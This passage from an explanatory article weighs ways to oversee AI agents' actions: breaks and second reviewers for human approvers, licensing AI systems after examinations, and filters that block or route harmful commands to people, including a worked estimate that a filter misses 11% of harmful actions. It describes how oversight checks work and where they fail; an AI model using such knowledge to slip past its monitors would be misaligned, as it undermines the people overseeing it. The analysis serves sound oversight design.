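Mitchell and colleagues also recommend changes to how employers organise the work, including compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts for long-running jobs and a second reviewer for consequential actions. They want to separate the approver from anyone who gains when the action goes ahead, and to remove targets that reward people for getting through more work. Scheduled breaks have the advantage that they don't depend on people noticing their own tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research in other fields for these proposals, but don't test them on people who approve agents' actions.

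Breaks alone would probably achieve little, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Separating the approver from the user removes the temptation to say yes just to finish the job. But it also takes the decision away from the person who knows what the request meant. A colleague reviewing a request to delete "old records" may not know whether that meant records older than 30 days or older than five years. For serious actions, an employer could ask the user to confirm what they meant and a database administrator to confirm what the command would do. Because they would be checking different things, they would be less likely to make the same mistake. A small company may have nobody to fill the second role.

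### Licensing the AI

Some health-policy researchers would examine the AI system instead of requiring a person to approve each of its decisions. In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a scheme for AI systems that treat patients with little supervision. Bergman discussed it in an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

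Under this proposal, a system would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. It would then work in a clinic for a trial period while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined scope, valid for a year or two. For example, it might take medical histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe drugs without a clinician. It would refer anything serious or outside its scope to a person.

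Bergman's main argument is that if a clinician has to supervise everything, AI can only help existing clinicians do more, which does little for a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The proposal isn't law, and Congress would need to create a new federal office for it.

The same idea could work for software agents. An examiner could give an agent 10,000 database jobs, many more than any human candidate could do, so luck would hardly affect the result. An agent that passed might be allowed to delete temporary files and test data without asking, but not live records.

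But a one-year licence fits badly with models that change every few months. Either each update needs a new examination, or the licence covers versions that nobody has examined. Good results at one site also may not carry over to another. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, as a reason for hospitals to test AI on their own patients, whatever the vendor reports.

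Licensing the AI also leaves important work for qualified people. Clinicians must judge the cases in the trial period and later receive the patients the system can't handle. Eric Bressman, another researcher in the interview, warns that clinicians who rely on AI may lose skills or never acquire them.

### Does a better system need better approvers?

These measures could make qualifications either unnecessary or more important. If software can block most harmful actions, fixed limits can contain many of the others, and a clear screen can help an ordinary person handle the rest, approvers would need no special qualification. But if software takes over the easy decisions and leaves people with the ambiguous or dangerous ones, each decision would depend more on the approver's competence.

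The value of training approvers depends largely on whether the software blocks a suspicious action or sends it to a person for approval. Suppose again that an approver handles 10,000 requests a year, one of which is harmful, and that a filter flags 89% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. If the filter blocks everything it flags, the approver never sees a harmful request, so training them would not help. If it sends flagged actions to the approver instead, they receive about 41 requests a year, and roughly 1 in 46 is harmful instead of 1 in 10,000.

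In that case, the 20-hour course is easier to justify. The approver still sees nearly all of the harmful requests, but so few harmless ones that extra caution costs almost nothing. With the same invented costs, the course would have to raise the hit rate by about 11 points to pay for itself in the first year, down from 21. The course doesn't help in either case with the 11% of harmful actions that the filter misses, because nobody sees them.

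To test the two readings directly, researchers could give requests flagged by a filter to people who had passed a competence test and people who had failed it. Half of each group would see an ordinary approval message and half the best available screen. Qualifications would matter less if the better screen brought those who failed close to those who passed, and more if a large gap remained. Yan found that ordinary users approve many flagged actions, but the study had no group of tested experts for comparison.

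Companies' incident records would help too. If most of the harm came from actions the filter had allowed without human approval, the remedy would be better filters and tighter limits. If most of it came from actions people had approved after a warning, the case for testing those people would be stronger, provided the screen had shown them what they needed to know.

Until such evidence exists, it is at least possible to say where each measure still relies on somebody's competence:

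| Measure | What a competent person still has to do |
|---|---|
| Automated review | Decide on actions that the classifier refers to them, and review changes to live systems |
| Fixed limits | Decide what the agent may never do, and update the limits when its work changes |
| Plan approval | Notice what the plan leaves out |
| Better screens | Work out what the facts mean for this task |
| Questions before approval | Know enough to give a sensible answer |
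| Breaks and rotation | Judge each request as before |
| Licensing the AI | Set and mark the examination, review trial cases and take over difficult ones |

Fixed limits make the most efficient use of expertise. One database administrator can spend a week deciding what an agent may never delete, test the rules on a copy of the database and ask a colleague to check them. The limits then protect every user of that agent, including those who approve requests without reading them.
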